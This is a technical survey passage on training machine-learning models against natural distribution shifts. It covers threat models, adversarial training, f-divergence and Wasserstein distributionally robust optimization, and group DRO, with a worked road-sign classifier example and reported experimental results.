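# Describing natural distribution shifts precisely enough to train against them

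## Threat models and natural distribution shifts

A machine-learning model is trained on data from a source distribution and used on data from a target distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the two. For example, a hospital may replace its scanners, or a model trained on photographs of a road in July may be used there in winter. Models usually make more mistakes after such shifts.

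Adversarial training is an existing method for making models withstand changes to their inputs. An algorithm alters each training example to make the model do as badly as possible on it, then trains the model on the altered version. This only works on alterations that someone has described beforehand. Such descriptions exist for deliberate attacks on images, for instance "no pixel changes by more than this amount", but there is no agreed description for natural shifts such as the onset of winter.

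We use one hypothetical example throughout. A company trains a road-sign classifier on pictures that its staff took in one country, in summer, by daylight. Once deployed, the classifier receives pictures taken at dusk, in snow or with a new camera. After the company expands, the classifier also receives pictures from a country where some of the same signs mean something else. Weather is a common example of distribution shift. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of vision models, describes a network that learned from clean, sunny images and may struggle in rain.

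### The min-max objective

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the $N$ training examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $L$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If all $N$ images show signs in July sunshine, the formula does not measure prediction errors on signs in snow.

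For adversarial training, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximization inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the source distribution and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on a given image, and the outer minimization adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The perturbation set of $x$, written $\mathcal{S}(x)$, contains the altered versions $x+\delta$ that should keep the label $y$. A common choice is an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, which lets every pixel change by at most $\epsilon$.

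Nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the set and repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the image back whenever it leaves the set. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they took 40 steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 0.3. After ordinary training, their network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but 6.4% of digits altered by a cruder one-step attack. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 89.3% under the strongest attack they reported. The corresponding figure on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, was 45.8%.

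They also attacked the finished networks at radii other than the one used in training. Accuracy held up at every radius below the training value, and on MNIST it fell sharply shortly above it. (The MNIST network also resisted changes bounded by a different norm, so the edge of the described set is not always the edge of the robustness.)

This dependence on $\mathcal{S}$ and $\epsilon$ is why a defence needs a threat model, a statement of which changes to its inputs or data a model must withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence because it makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. Suppose the sign company claims only that its classifier "is robust". Either a critic can refute that at once by painting a sign black, or no one can ever refute it, because the company may call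 every failure unfair. If the company instead claims robustness to changes with an $\ell_2$ norm (the straight-line distance between the original and changed images) of at most 1.5, the claim can be tested. An attack that moves each pixel by less than 0.1 but exceeds that distance would be worth knowing about, but it would not refute the claim. More recently, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

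Training depends on the threat model even more directly than testing does. PGD needs a set of allowed perturbations to project onto. If $\delta$ were unlimited, the inner maximization could turn an image of a stop sign into one of a speed limit sign while the label remained "stop".

In security work, a threat model usually covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Natural shifts such as snow have no goals or knowledge, so their threat model needs only the counterpart of capabilities, a list of the changes that can happen. Carlini and colleagues give one reason to look for the worst of these changes even though no attacker is choosing them. A deliberate search for the worst case can find rare failures that random testing is likely to miss. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so random testing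 can hardly distinguish that system from one that never fails.

### Natural shifts, synthetic shifts, and what changes in them

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural when the test data consist only of unmodified images, and synthetic when someone has edited existing images to produce it. For example, adding fog to summer photographs with software produces a synthetic shift, while using photographs taken on a foggy morning produces a natural one. The editing program is itself a description of a synthetic shift. Taori and colleagues point out that natural variations have no precise definition, since no one created them. One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had earlier collected to reproduce the test set of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled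 photographs. Both sets can be downloaded, but no formula turns an image from one into an image from the other.

It also matters which part of the distribution moves. The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factors into two pieces:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) calls a change in $P(X)$ an X-shift (also known as covariate shift) and a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ a Y|X-shift (also known as concept shift). Real shifts contain some of each. Dusk, snow and the new camera are mainly X-shifts, because they change how the pictures look, but a dim picture of a stop sign still has the same correct label. The new country brings a Y|X-shift, because the same picture has a different correct label there.

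Liu and colleagues consider Y|X-shifts less likely in computer vision, where people label images by looking at them, than in tabular data, where a relevant variable may be missing. Their example is disease prevalence, which depends on diet, exercise and smoking. Medical datasets often omit these factors, which vary between populations. In the foreign road sign example, the missing variable is the country. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) identifies the main difficulty in tabular data: the source data may contain little information about the target. Similarly, the company could not learn what a sign means abroad from more pictures taken in its home country.

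### Two levels at which to write the set

A perturbation set belongs to one input. The alternative is to write down a set of whole distributions, an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and to train against the worst distribution in it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

This is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Every perturbation set defines an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains all the distributions that result from moving each source image within its own $\mathcal{S}(x)$ without changing its label. With this $\mathcal{U}$, the two min-max problems are the same. But many uncertainty sets have no equivalent perturbation set for single images, as the road-sign classifier shows.

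| Change | Perturbation set | Uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk | A darker version of each daylight picture | Also a change in the share of dark pictures |
| Snow | Flakes in front of the sign, snow on part of its face | Also signs that road crews put out only in winter |
| New camera | Altered colour and sharpness, with a separate choice for each picture | One alteration common to all pictures |
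| Country with other meanings | Nothing, since the label is fixed | The same picture with another label |

The right-hand column lists what an uncertainty set can contain, but a particular set may well contain less. For example, a set formed only by changing the proportions of the summer pictures includes no pictures of snow.

The camera row needs some explanation. Let $C$ be a collection of possible cameras and $c(x)$ the picture that camera $c$ would take of the scene in $x$. Then

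$$\max_{c\in C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,c(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{c\in C} L(\theta,c(x),y)\Big]$$

On the left, one camera takes all the pictures, and the maximization picks the worst camera. On the right, the perturbation set lets the maximization pick a different camera for every picture. Suppose there are two cameras, and each makes the classifier fail on a different tenth of the signs. The true worst case is a 10% error rate, but the perturbation set gives 20%, which neither camera would produce alone. So even when a perturbation set can express a shift, it may overstate the error the shift causes.

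Being able to express the foreign-country shift does not make it trainable. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains both countries, any single answer to the ambiguous sign is wrong in one of them. If the sign is equally common in both and nothing else separates their losses, the min-max solution under the usual cross-entropy loss is to give each meaning a probability of one half, which helps drivers in neither country. Liu and colleagues point out that, under Y|X-shifts in general, a model may have to do worse on some distributions to do well on another. The remedies they list include collecting the missing variable or collecting data from the target. For the sign classifier, that would mean adding the country as an input, along with labelled pictures from the foreign country.

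### Four demands on a usable set

To be useful for training, a set must contain the shifts that will occur (coverage) and exclude those that will not (tightness). Its labels must stay correct, and the inner maximization must be feasible to compute.

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) made coverage measurable. Given a distance $d$ between images, a set around an image $x$ covers a real altered version $\tilde{x}$, up to an error $\delta$ (here a number, not a change to an image), if it contains some $x'$ with $d(x',\tilde{x})<\delta$. The sign company could photograph a sign from the same spot at noon and at dusk, then check whether the set around the noon picture contains anything close to the dusk picture. For sets that come with a probability distribution, the paper adds a second test, which is that real altered images should be likely under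 that distribution. This test also reflects tightness, because a distribution spread over many unreal images gives little probability to the real ones.

Carlini and colleagues note that the common definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes leave the true class alone. This assumption fails when the allowed changes are large enough. Mądry and colleagues show that once every pixel may move by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, any image can become uniformly grey. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, dealt with the problem by inspecting the distorted images. They stopped increasing the size of a distortion when the images began to confuse people, or earlier if even an adversarially trained model had dropped below 25% accuracy.

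The computational requirement rules out many otherwise attractive sets. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of adversarial robustness, reports that the maximization is generally hard when the set is not a norm ball, mostly because standard gradient methods work badly there. It is sometimes possible, however. Kang and colleagues rewrote simulated fog and snow so that a gradient method could adjust the fog pattern, or the brightness and direction of the flakes. The optimized snow was lighter than random heavy snow but exposed more errors. It is still simulated, though, and being able to optimize over it does not show whether real snow lies in the set.

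Coverage and tightness conflict. If the white face of a sign has pixel value 0.9 at noon and 0.3 at dusk, a set that bounds the change in each pixel needs a radius of at least 0.6 to contain the dusk image. At that radius, the perturbation set of every sign also contains the uniform mid-grey image. This makes the set useless for training, because a classifier can give the grey image only one label and so cannot have a guaranteed accuracy above the share of the most common sign.

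The company could describe dusk more narrowly, as a dimming of the whole picture:

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{a\,x : \tfrac{1}{3}\le a\le 1\}$$

The inner maximization now searches over a single number, the signs stay legible, and the threat model includes the face at 0.3. It doesn't include the orange tint of a low sun, the glare of headlights, or the blur of a longer exposure. The company can add a parameter for each. Every addition improves coverage but also admits combinations that never happen, such as strong headlight glare on a sign at full noon brightness, and the inner maximization will return those combinations whenever they raise the loss.

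Training against a loose set also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Kang and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with different per-pixel radii, measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Accuracy on unaltered images was 86.7% with normal training, 83.9% at radius 4 and 70.8% at radius 32. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained against a strong attack gave every image the same label.

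### Who named the gap

Researchers can, then, at least state and check all four demands for norm balls. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that for most common corruptions of images the field still lacked a "proper mathematical characterization of the set of plausible perturbations". They concluded that no one can evaluate worst-case robustness to the shifts that occur as long as the metric behind the attacks fails to match those shifts. Wong and Kolter similarly complained that real-world changes can be virtually impossible to write down as equations, and they proposed learning the set from examples instead.

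In *Beyond Adversaries*, a 2023 workshop talk, Raghunathan discussed distribution shifts in general, not only corruptions. She said that an adversarial threat model sometimes captures the shift, but in many cases no convenient one does. Even in those cases, she pointed to large models trained on broad data as a way to improve robustness.

Recent texts still leave this gap open. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats a point from 2020 work that a model of natural variation may not be known in advance, in which case it has to come from data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, works at the level of distributions. It leaves the modeller to specify a family of plausible target environments, but requires the source and target to share a conditional distribution, a representation or a mechanism.

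## The set as all distributions close to the training data

A modeller can avoid listing changes altogether by choosing a distance between distributions, then training against everything within a given distance of the source data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\ D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the source distribution, $D$ is the distance and $\rho$ is the radius, so the uncertainty set is a ball around $P$. The road-sign company would only have to specify how far the target distribution may lie from that of its summer pictures, without knowing whether dusk, snow or a new camera comes next.

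This is attractive because people often don't know the cause of a shift when they train the model. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Outcomes took a year to observe, so the training data stopped at customers who had joined by September 2012. In October 2012 the retailer offered "buy one, get two free"; its earlier discounts had never exceeded 20%. A neural network's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random customer who leaves above a random one who stays) fell from 0.729 before the campaign to 0.676 on customers who joined a year after it. Different people were now buying, which is an X-shift. There was also a Y|X-shift, since large email discounts had been associated with customers leaving and were now associated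 with customers staying. Duan and colleagues recommend DRO for situations like this, where the retailer had no outcomes for the later customers when it trained the model.

Training against a ball also guarantees that the expected loss on any target distribution inside it will not exceed the maximum that training minimized. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add that no other parameters give a smaller bound of this kind. The guarantee does not cover targets outside the ball, and which distributions lie inside depends on the distance used to define it.

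### Reweighting the data: f-divergence balls

An f-divergence compares how probable each example is under $Q$ and under $P$. If $w(x,y)$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, then

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(w)\big]$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so an unchanged distribution is at distance zero. The choice $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$-divergence, and $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The inner maximization then becomes a search over weights:

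$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[w\,L\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1,\ \ \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]\le\rho$$

Each training step computes the loss on every example, finds the worst weights, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose the sign classifier has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of its training pictures and 1.0 on the other 10%, which show signs in deep shade. The mean loss is 0.19. In a $\chi^2$ ball of radius 0.5, the weights that raise the mean loss most are 4 for the shaded pictures and 2/3 for the rest. Shaded pictures then make up 40% of the weighted data, and the mean loss is 0.46.

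A target with 40% shaded pictures therefore lies inside this ball. The shifts to snow and to the new camera lie outside an f-divergence ball of any radius, because reweighting the training data adds no new pictures. Each distribution in the ball reweights the training pairs of picture and label, so the ball can contain a Y|X-shift if both labels already occur with the same kind of picture. The company's data contain no signs with their foreign meaning, so the shift to the new country also lies outside the ball.

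In one experiment, Duchi and Namkoong replaced a small share of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typed digits, and varied that share. They measured errors on typed digits after ordinary training and after training against a $\chi^2$ ball of radius 50.

| Typed digits in the training data | Error on typed digits, ordinary | Error, robust | Error on typed 9s, ordinary | Error on typed 9s, robust |
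|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

Robust training helped in every row and raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. But when the training data contained no typed digits, it lowered the overall error by only about half a point and raised the error on typed 6s from 35.63% to 38.39%. Adding sixty typed digits to ordinary training lowered the error by more than five points. A company that can get even a few dozen pictures from the target distribution should probably add them to its training data before trying robust training.

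### The worst share of the data

The easiest f-divergence ball to interpret limits every weight to at most $1/\alpha$. The worst case is then the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data, which has the name conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count. Duchi and Namkoong show that the corresponding uncertainty set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source. This is a strong advantage because, with $\alpha=0.1$, the company protects any tenth of its pictures, whether the shaded ones, the oldest signs or those taken by one careless photographer, without anyone having to identify these groups.

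In the example above, the worst tenth of the data is the shaded pictures, which have an average loss of 1.0. The worst fifth also includes an equal number of easy pictures, so its average loss is $(1.0+0.1)/2=0.55$.

Now suppose that half of the high-loss tenth has a high loss because someone labelled the pictures wrongly. These pictures are 5% of the data, but robust training gives them much more influence:

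| Objective | Value | Weight on each high-loss picture | Mislabelled pictures' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.19 | 1 | 5% |
| Worst fifth | 0.55 | 5 | 25% |
| Worst tenth | 1.0 | 10 | 50% |

If the classifier learns the correctly labelled half and brings the loss on that half down to 0.1, the worst-tenth objective falls to 0.55, of which 0.5 comes from wrong labels. After that, the classifier can lower the objective much further only by fitting the wrong labels. No choice of $\alpha$ solves this, because the weights depend only on the loss, and a hard picture and a mislabelled one can have the same loss.

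The size of the ball also affects how much data the method needs. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$, where a smaller $k$ gives a larger ball. For $k\ge2$, the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the best achievable worst-case loss shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For $k=1.5$ it shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the gap takes eight times the data instead of four times. They prove that no method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors, because the worst case depends on events that are rare in the sample.

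They leave open how to choose $f$ and $\rho$ but offer two rules of thumb. One is to split held-out data into groups by label and choose the settings that do best on the worst group. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. In simulations, the second rule worked even for rare groups quite unlike that subpopulation.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

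In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) raised a more basic objection to f-divergence balls. Companies usually care about the error rate, which is the average of a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hu and colleagues proved that, under this loss, the worst case over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rate, so minimizing one also minimizes the other, as long as the worst case stays below 100%.

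A sign classifier might be wrong on 10% of the pictures, namely all the shaded ones, while a second is wrong on 11%, spread evenly over shaded and sunny pictures. If the share of shaded pictures rises to 40%, the first is wrong 40% of the time and the second still 11%, so the company should prefer the second. But in the $\chi^2$ ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case error is $e+\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ for an ordinary error rate $e$ (up to one half), which gives 40% for the first classifier and 42% for the second. The second classifier's figure is this high because the ball contains a distribution that gives extra weight to exactly the pictures it gets wrong, although they have nothing else in common and no natural shift would make just those pictures more frequent.

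In practice, training minimizes a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the cross-entropy loss. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers this case, assuming that $f$ is differentiable, the model can represent any function, and $P$ is fully known. The robust classifier then makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the source distribution, except possibly on inputs that have no weight in the worst case. For example, suppose that in a set of pictures that look alike, 95% are labelled "stop" and 5% are wrongly labelled "yield". Ordinary training gives "stop" a probability of 0.95, while training against the same $\chi^2$ ball gives it about 0.73. A larger radius lowers this probability further, but never below one half, so the classifier becomes less confident without changing its answer.

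A third theorem drops the assumptions about the model and the data but covers only models with a single numerical output, such as two-class classifiers. Any solution that robust training reaches is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good because it makes training sensitive to outliers. This fits their experiments with linear models, in which training against a KL ball gave a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight datasets.

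The second theorem does not rule out gains for real models, which cannot represent every function. The digit classifiers above had a linear final layer on fixed features, so they had to do worse on some digits to do better on others, and reweighting changed that balance. Duchi and Namkoong note that the robust and ordinary solutions are the same when a linear regression model is correct and its noise is symmetric with a single peak. So reweighting is most likely to help when a model cannot fit all parts of the data at once.

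Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to have the user sort the data into groups and let the maximization change only the groups' proportions. With "shaded" and "sunny" as groups, the worst-case error is still 40% for the first sign classifier but only 11% for the second, which ranks them correctly. On a dataset of letters grouped by class, the method raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3% but cut the worst-case error over group proportions from 36.6% to 22.5%. That worst-case error was measured on the same shift the method trained for. The method also requires someone to supply the groups, as does group DRO, which the next section covers.

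### Learning the weights

A learned adversary narrows the set without requiring groups. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) represents the worst-case distribution as a language model $q_\psi$ with parameters $\psi$, which assigns a probability to each text together with its label. The uncertainty set contains only distributions that such a model can express and that lie within a KL limit of the source. Because the weights come from a model of the text, similar sentences should get similar weights, which should make it harder for the maximization to single out unrelated mistakes.

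The classifier trains only on real examples, each weighted by $q_\psi(x,y)/q_{\psi_0}(x,y)$, where $q_\psi$ is the language model and $q_{\psi_0}$ is the same model before it is trained to favor examples with high loss. The language model trains on the same examples, weighting each one by an amount that grows exponentially with the classifier's loss on it.

This second step replaces the direct maximization, which was too unstable. On a toy problem with two groups of points, the direct version always diverged. Adding the KL limit gave 58.4% accuracy on the worse group, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs. The replacement gave 64.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

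In one test, Michel and colleagues added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative film reviews and 5% of the positive ones in the training data, so a classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of a negative review. They then grouped reviews by label and by whether they had the marker, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four groups. Ordinary training reached 2.2%, training against an ordinary KL ball reached 28.1%, and training against the learned set reached 35.0%. A method that was given the groups reached 67.7%. Training against the learned set lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 84.2%.

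They also tested the methods on two collections of tweets labelled for toxic language, grouping the tweets by label and by the writer's variety of English, which another classifier had estimated. On the first collection, worst-group accuracy was 53.2% with ordinary training, 54.1% with the KL ball and 69.1% with the learned set, and average accuracy hardly changed. On the second, worst-group accuracy was 19.6% with ordinary training and 30.3% with the learned set, but results varied by about ten points between runs.

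These gains over a plain ball depend on knowing when to stop training. On the film reviews, choosing the stopping point by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of zero. Michel and colleagues instead kept the language models from earlier in training and chose the classifier with the best worst-case performance across them. The method also has the same limit as every f-divergence ball, because a finite KL divergence keeps $q_\psi$ within the support of the source.

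### Moving the data: Wasserstein balls

To contain snow, a ball needs a distance that allows new examples. The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of mass and measures the cheapest way to move one pile into the shape of another:

$$W_c(Q,P)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are examples, $c(z,z')$ is the cost of turning one into the other, and $\pi$ is a plan specifying how much mass moves from each $z$ to each $z'$. If $c$ is the Euclidean distance between images, a radius of 5 includes both a target in which every image has moved by 5 and one in which a tenth of the images have moved by 50.

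The maximization runs over all distributions, including those on images nobody has taken, so no computer can enumerate them. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, start from a known reformulation. In the notation used here, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{z}\big[L(\theta,z)-\lambda\,c(z_i,z)\big]\Big\}$$

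For each training example $z_i$, the inner maximization searches for an altered example $z$ that has a high loss after subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of distance from $z_i$. This is close to adversarial training, but with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit on how far each image can change. Hu and colleagues cite 2017 work by Aman Sinha and colleagues as showing that using a Wasserstein ball can make classifiers robust to adversarial examples.

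The inner maximization is still difficult in general. Villuendas and colleagues replace it with a smooth average over random points near each training example. This suits gradient methods, but the number of points needed becomes a problem when examples have many dimensions. Their convergence results also assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, which rules out neural networks. Duchi and Namkoong consider the main advantage of Wasserstein balls to be that they can include new examples, and the main drawback to be that they are hard to compute with.

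A Wasserstein ball can contain dusk, snow and new cameras if its radius is large enough. It can also contain the foreign country if $c$ puts a finite cost $\kappa$ on changing a label. If the ambiguous sign makes up 2% of the pictures, relabelling it costs $0.02\kappa$. But a ball large enough to contain that relabelling also contains the relabelling of any other 2% of the pictures.

The harder question is whether the radius can be large enough without admitting nonsense. Take a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. It has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values. Darkening each by 0.2 leaves a sign perfectly legible, but moves the image a Euclidean distance of

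$$0.2\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 78$$

If every picture darkens in this way, the target distribution is also at a Wasserstein distance of 78, since no transport plan can shift the average image as far while moving the pictures less.

Adversarial training uses much smaller distances. Kang and colleagues trained networks against changes of up to 4 per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255, which limits the Euclidean distance to 6 for an image of this size. At a radius of 32, which had already greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images, the limit was 49. The Euclidean limit of 1.5 in the earlier example of a testable claim is about one-fiftieth of 78.

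A change that alters the meaning of a sign can be small in pixel distance. Repainting an area of 20×20 pixels, enough to close a 3 into an 8, moves the image by about 28 if each value changes by 0.8. A speed limit sign of 80 is therefore closer to a sign of 30 than to itself in dimmer light. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated photographs typically lie about 137 apart, so a ball of radius 78 would let the maximization swap more than half of all pictures for unrelated ones and keep the old labels. Pixel distance is thus a poor measure of natural change, because a ball built on it must either exclude a mild change of light or include training data whose labels don't match the pictures.

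### Costs from estimated shifts

The problem lies in the cost $c$, which the modeller can choose. In tabular data, each column has a meaning, so the modeller can assign low costs to likely changes and high costs to unlikely ones. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) does this for logistic regression. It fixes the labels by setting $\kappa$ to infinity and gives each column its own cost.

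For a numerical column, an expert or past data supply a range $\pm u$ and the probability $p$ that a value will shift by no more than that. Assuming that shifts follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides, Sun and colleagues set the cost per unit of change to

$$\gamma=\frac{-\log(1-p)}{u}$$

For a column with $m$ categories whose entries stay the same with probability $p$, changing an entry counts as a distance of $\log\big(p(m-1)/(1-p)\big)$. The radius is $-\log\tau$, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1 and smaller values give more protection.

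Suppose the company replaces its pictures with a table of measurements. It is 90% sure that brightness will shift by at most 0.3 and that the measured width of a sign will shift by at most 0.05. The distance then weights a unit of brightness by 7.7 and a unit of width by 46, which trades off the two shifts much more sensibly than pixel distance does. With $\tau=0.1$, the radius is 2.3, which allows an average shift of 0.3 in brightness or 0.05 in width, but not both.

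The company's probability estimates work well for setting the relative costs, but they don't determine the radius by themselves, so the radius still needs to be checked against them. Suppose the table has a column for the type of road, with five categories, and the company is 95% sure that an entry will stay the same. Changing an entry then has a cost of 4.3, so a radius of 2.3 allows up to 53% of the entries to change, although the company expected only 5% to change. Reducing the permitted share to 5% would require a $\tau$ of about 0.8.

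Sun and colleagues report that their method achieves up to 18% higher average AUROC and up to 48% higher worst-case AUROC than an earlier method that treats all columns as equally likely to shift. These are the largest gains across their datasets, and typical gains were smaller. They also report that rough or mistaken estimates of the shifts did little damage. Their method needs columns that an expert can judge one at a time, so it does not suit raw pixels.

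### Robust relative to which ball

Even a well-calibrated ball protects against only one kind of change. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) calculate how fast the worst-case loss rises as a ball grows from radius zero, and find that the rate depends on a different feature of the losses for each distance. For the $\chi^2$-divergence, that feature is their standard deviation. In the shaded-sign example, the loss rose from 0.19 to 0.46, and the difference of 0.27 is exactly the standard deviation of the losses. For a Wasserstein ball, the feature is the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance an example moves.

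These differences can reverse a decision. In one example, a shop buys items at 2 each and sells them at 10. It pays a penalty of 4 for each customer it cannot serve, and unsold items are worthless. Demand is usually low but sometimes very high. Based on 100 past observations, the ordinary solution is to order 24 items. A $\chi^2$ ball raises the order to 44. A ball that caps how much any outcome's probability may grow, the kind of set behind CVaR, lowers it to 18. Judged by the $\chi^2$ ball, ordering 18 is less robust than ordering 24. A Wasserstein ball leaves the order at 24 over a wide range of radii, because every order between the lowest and highest observed demand is equally sensitive to small changes in demand.

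Robustness also reduced profit here. A $\chi^2$ ball of radius 0.114 lowered the shop's sensitivity from 211 to 190 but cut its expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3.

Gotoh and colleagues still use balls, but suggest looking at the spread of costs under the ordinary solution, deciding which part of it is dangerous, and choosing a distance that penalizes that part. For the shop, the danger lies in rare, very high demand, which favours the $\chi^2$ ball. This is sound advice, but it gives up part of the original promise. The modeller may not need to know what will cause the shift, but still has to know which errors would be worst and which changes are plausible enough to be assigned a small distance.

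## The set built from observed environments and causal mechanisms

A modeller who can't tell which changes are plausible can look at changes that have already happened. Many datasets come from several environments (known sources such as hospitals, regions or years), and the differences between them are real examples of natural shift. The modeller may also know how the data are generated, and therefore which step of that process can change. For instance, a hospital can change its policy on ordering laboratory tests without changing how a disease affects the results. Either kind of knowledge can give a much smaller uncertainty set than a distance ball.

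### Mixtures of known groups

Group DRO starts from training data that someone has sorted into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The uncertainty set is every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}$$

The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture is worse than the worst single group. The inner maximization therefore reduces to finding the group with the highest average loss.

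Suppose the road-sign company has pictures from an open region, where 10% of signs are in shade, and from a wooded region, where 30% are. Its classifier has a loss of 0.1 on sunny pictures and 1.1 on shaded ones, so its risk (expected loss) is 0.2 in the open region and 0.4 in the wooded one. Mixtures of the two regions have between 10% and 30% shaded pictures, so the highest risk group DRO considers is 0.4. Only the share of wooded pictures can vary, so the maximization cannot single out unrelated mistakes as it can in an f-divergence ball.

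In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed one group for each combination of the correct label and an attribute that a network might use as a shortcut. They built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. Water birds usually appear against water, so water birds on land are the rarest group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the worst group at test time.

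| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary, standard settings | Group DRO, standard settings | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

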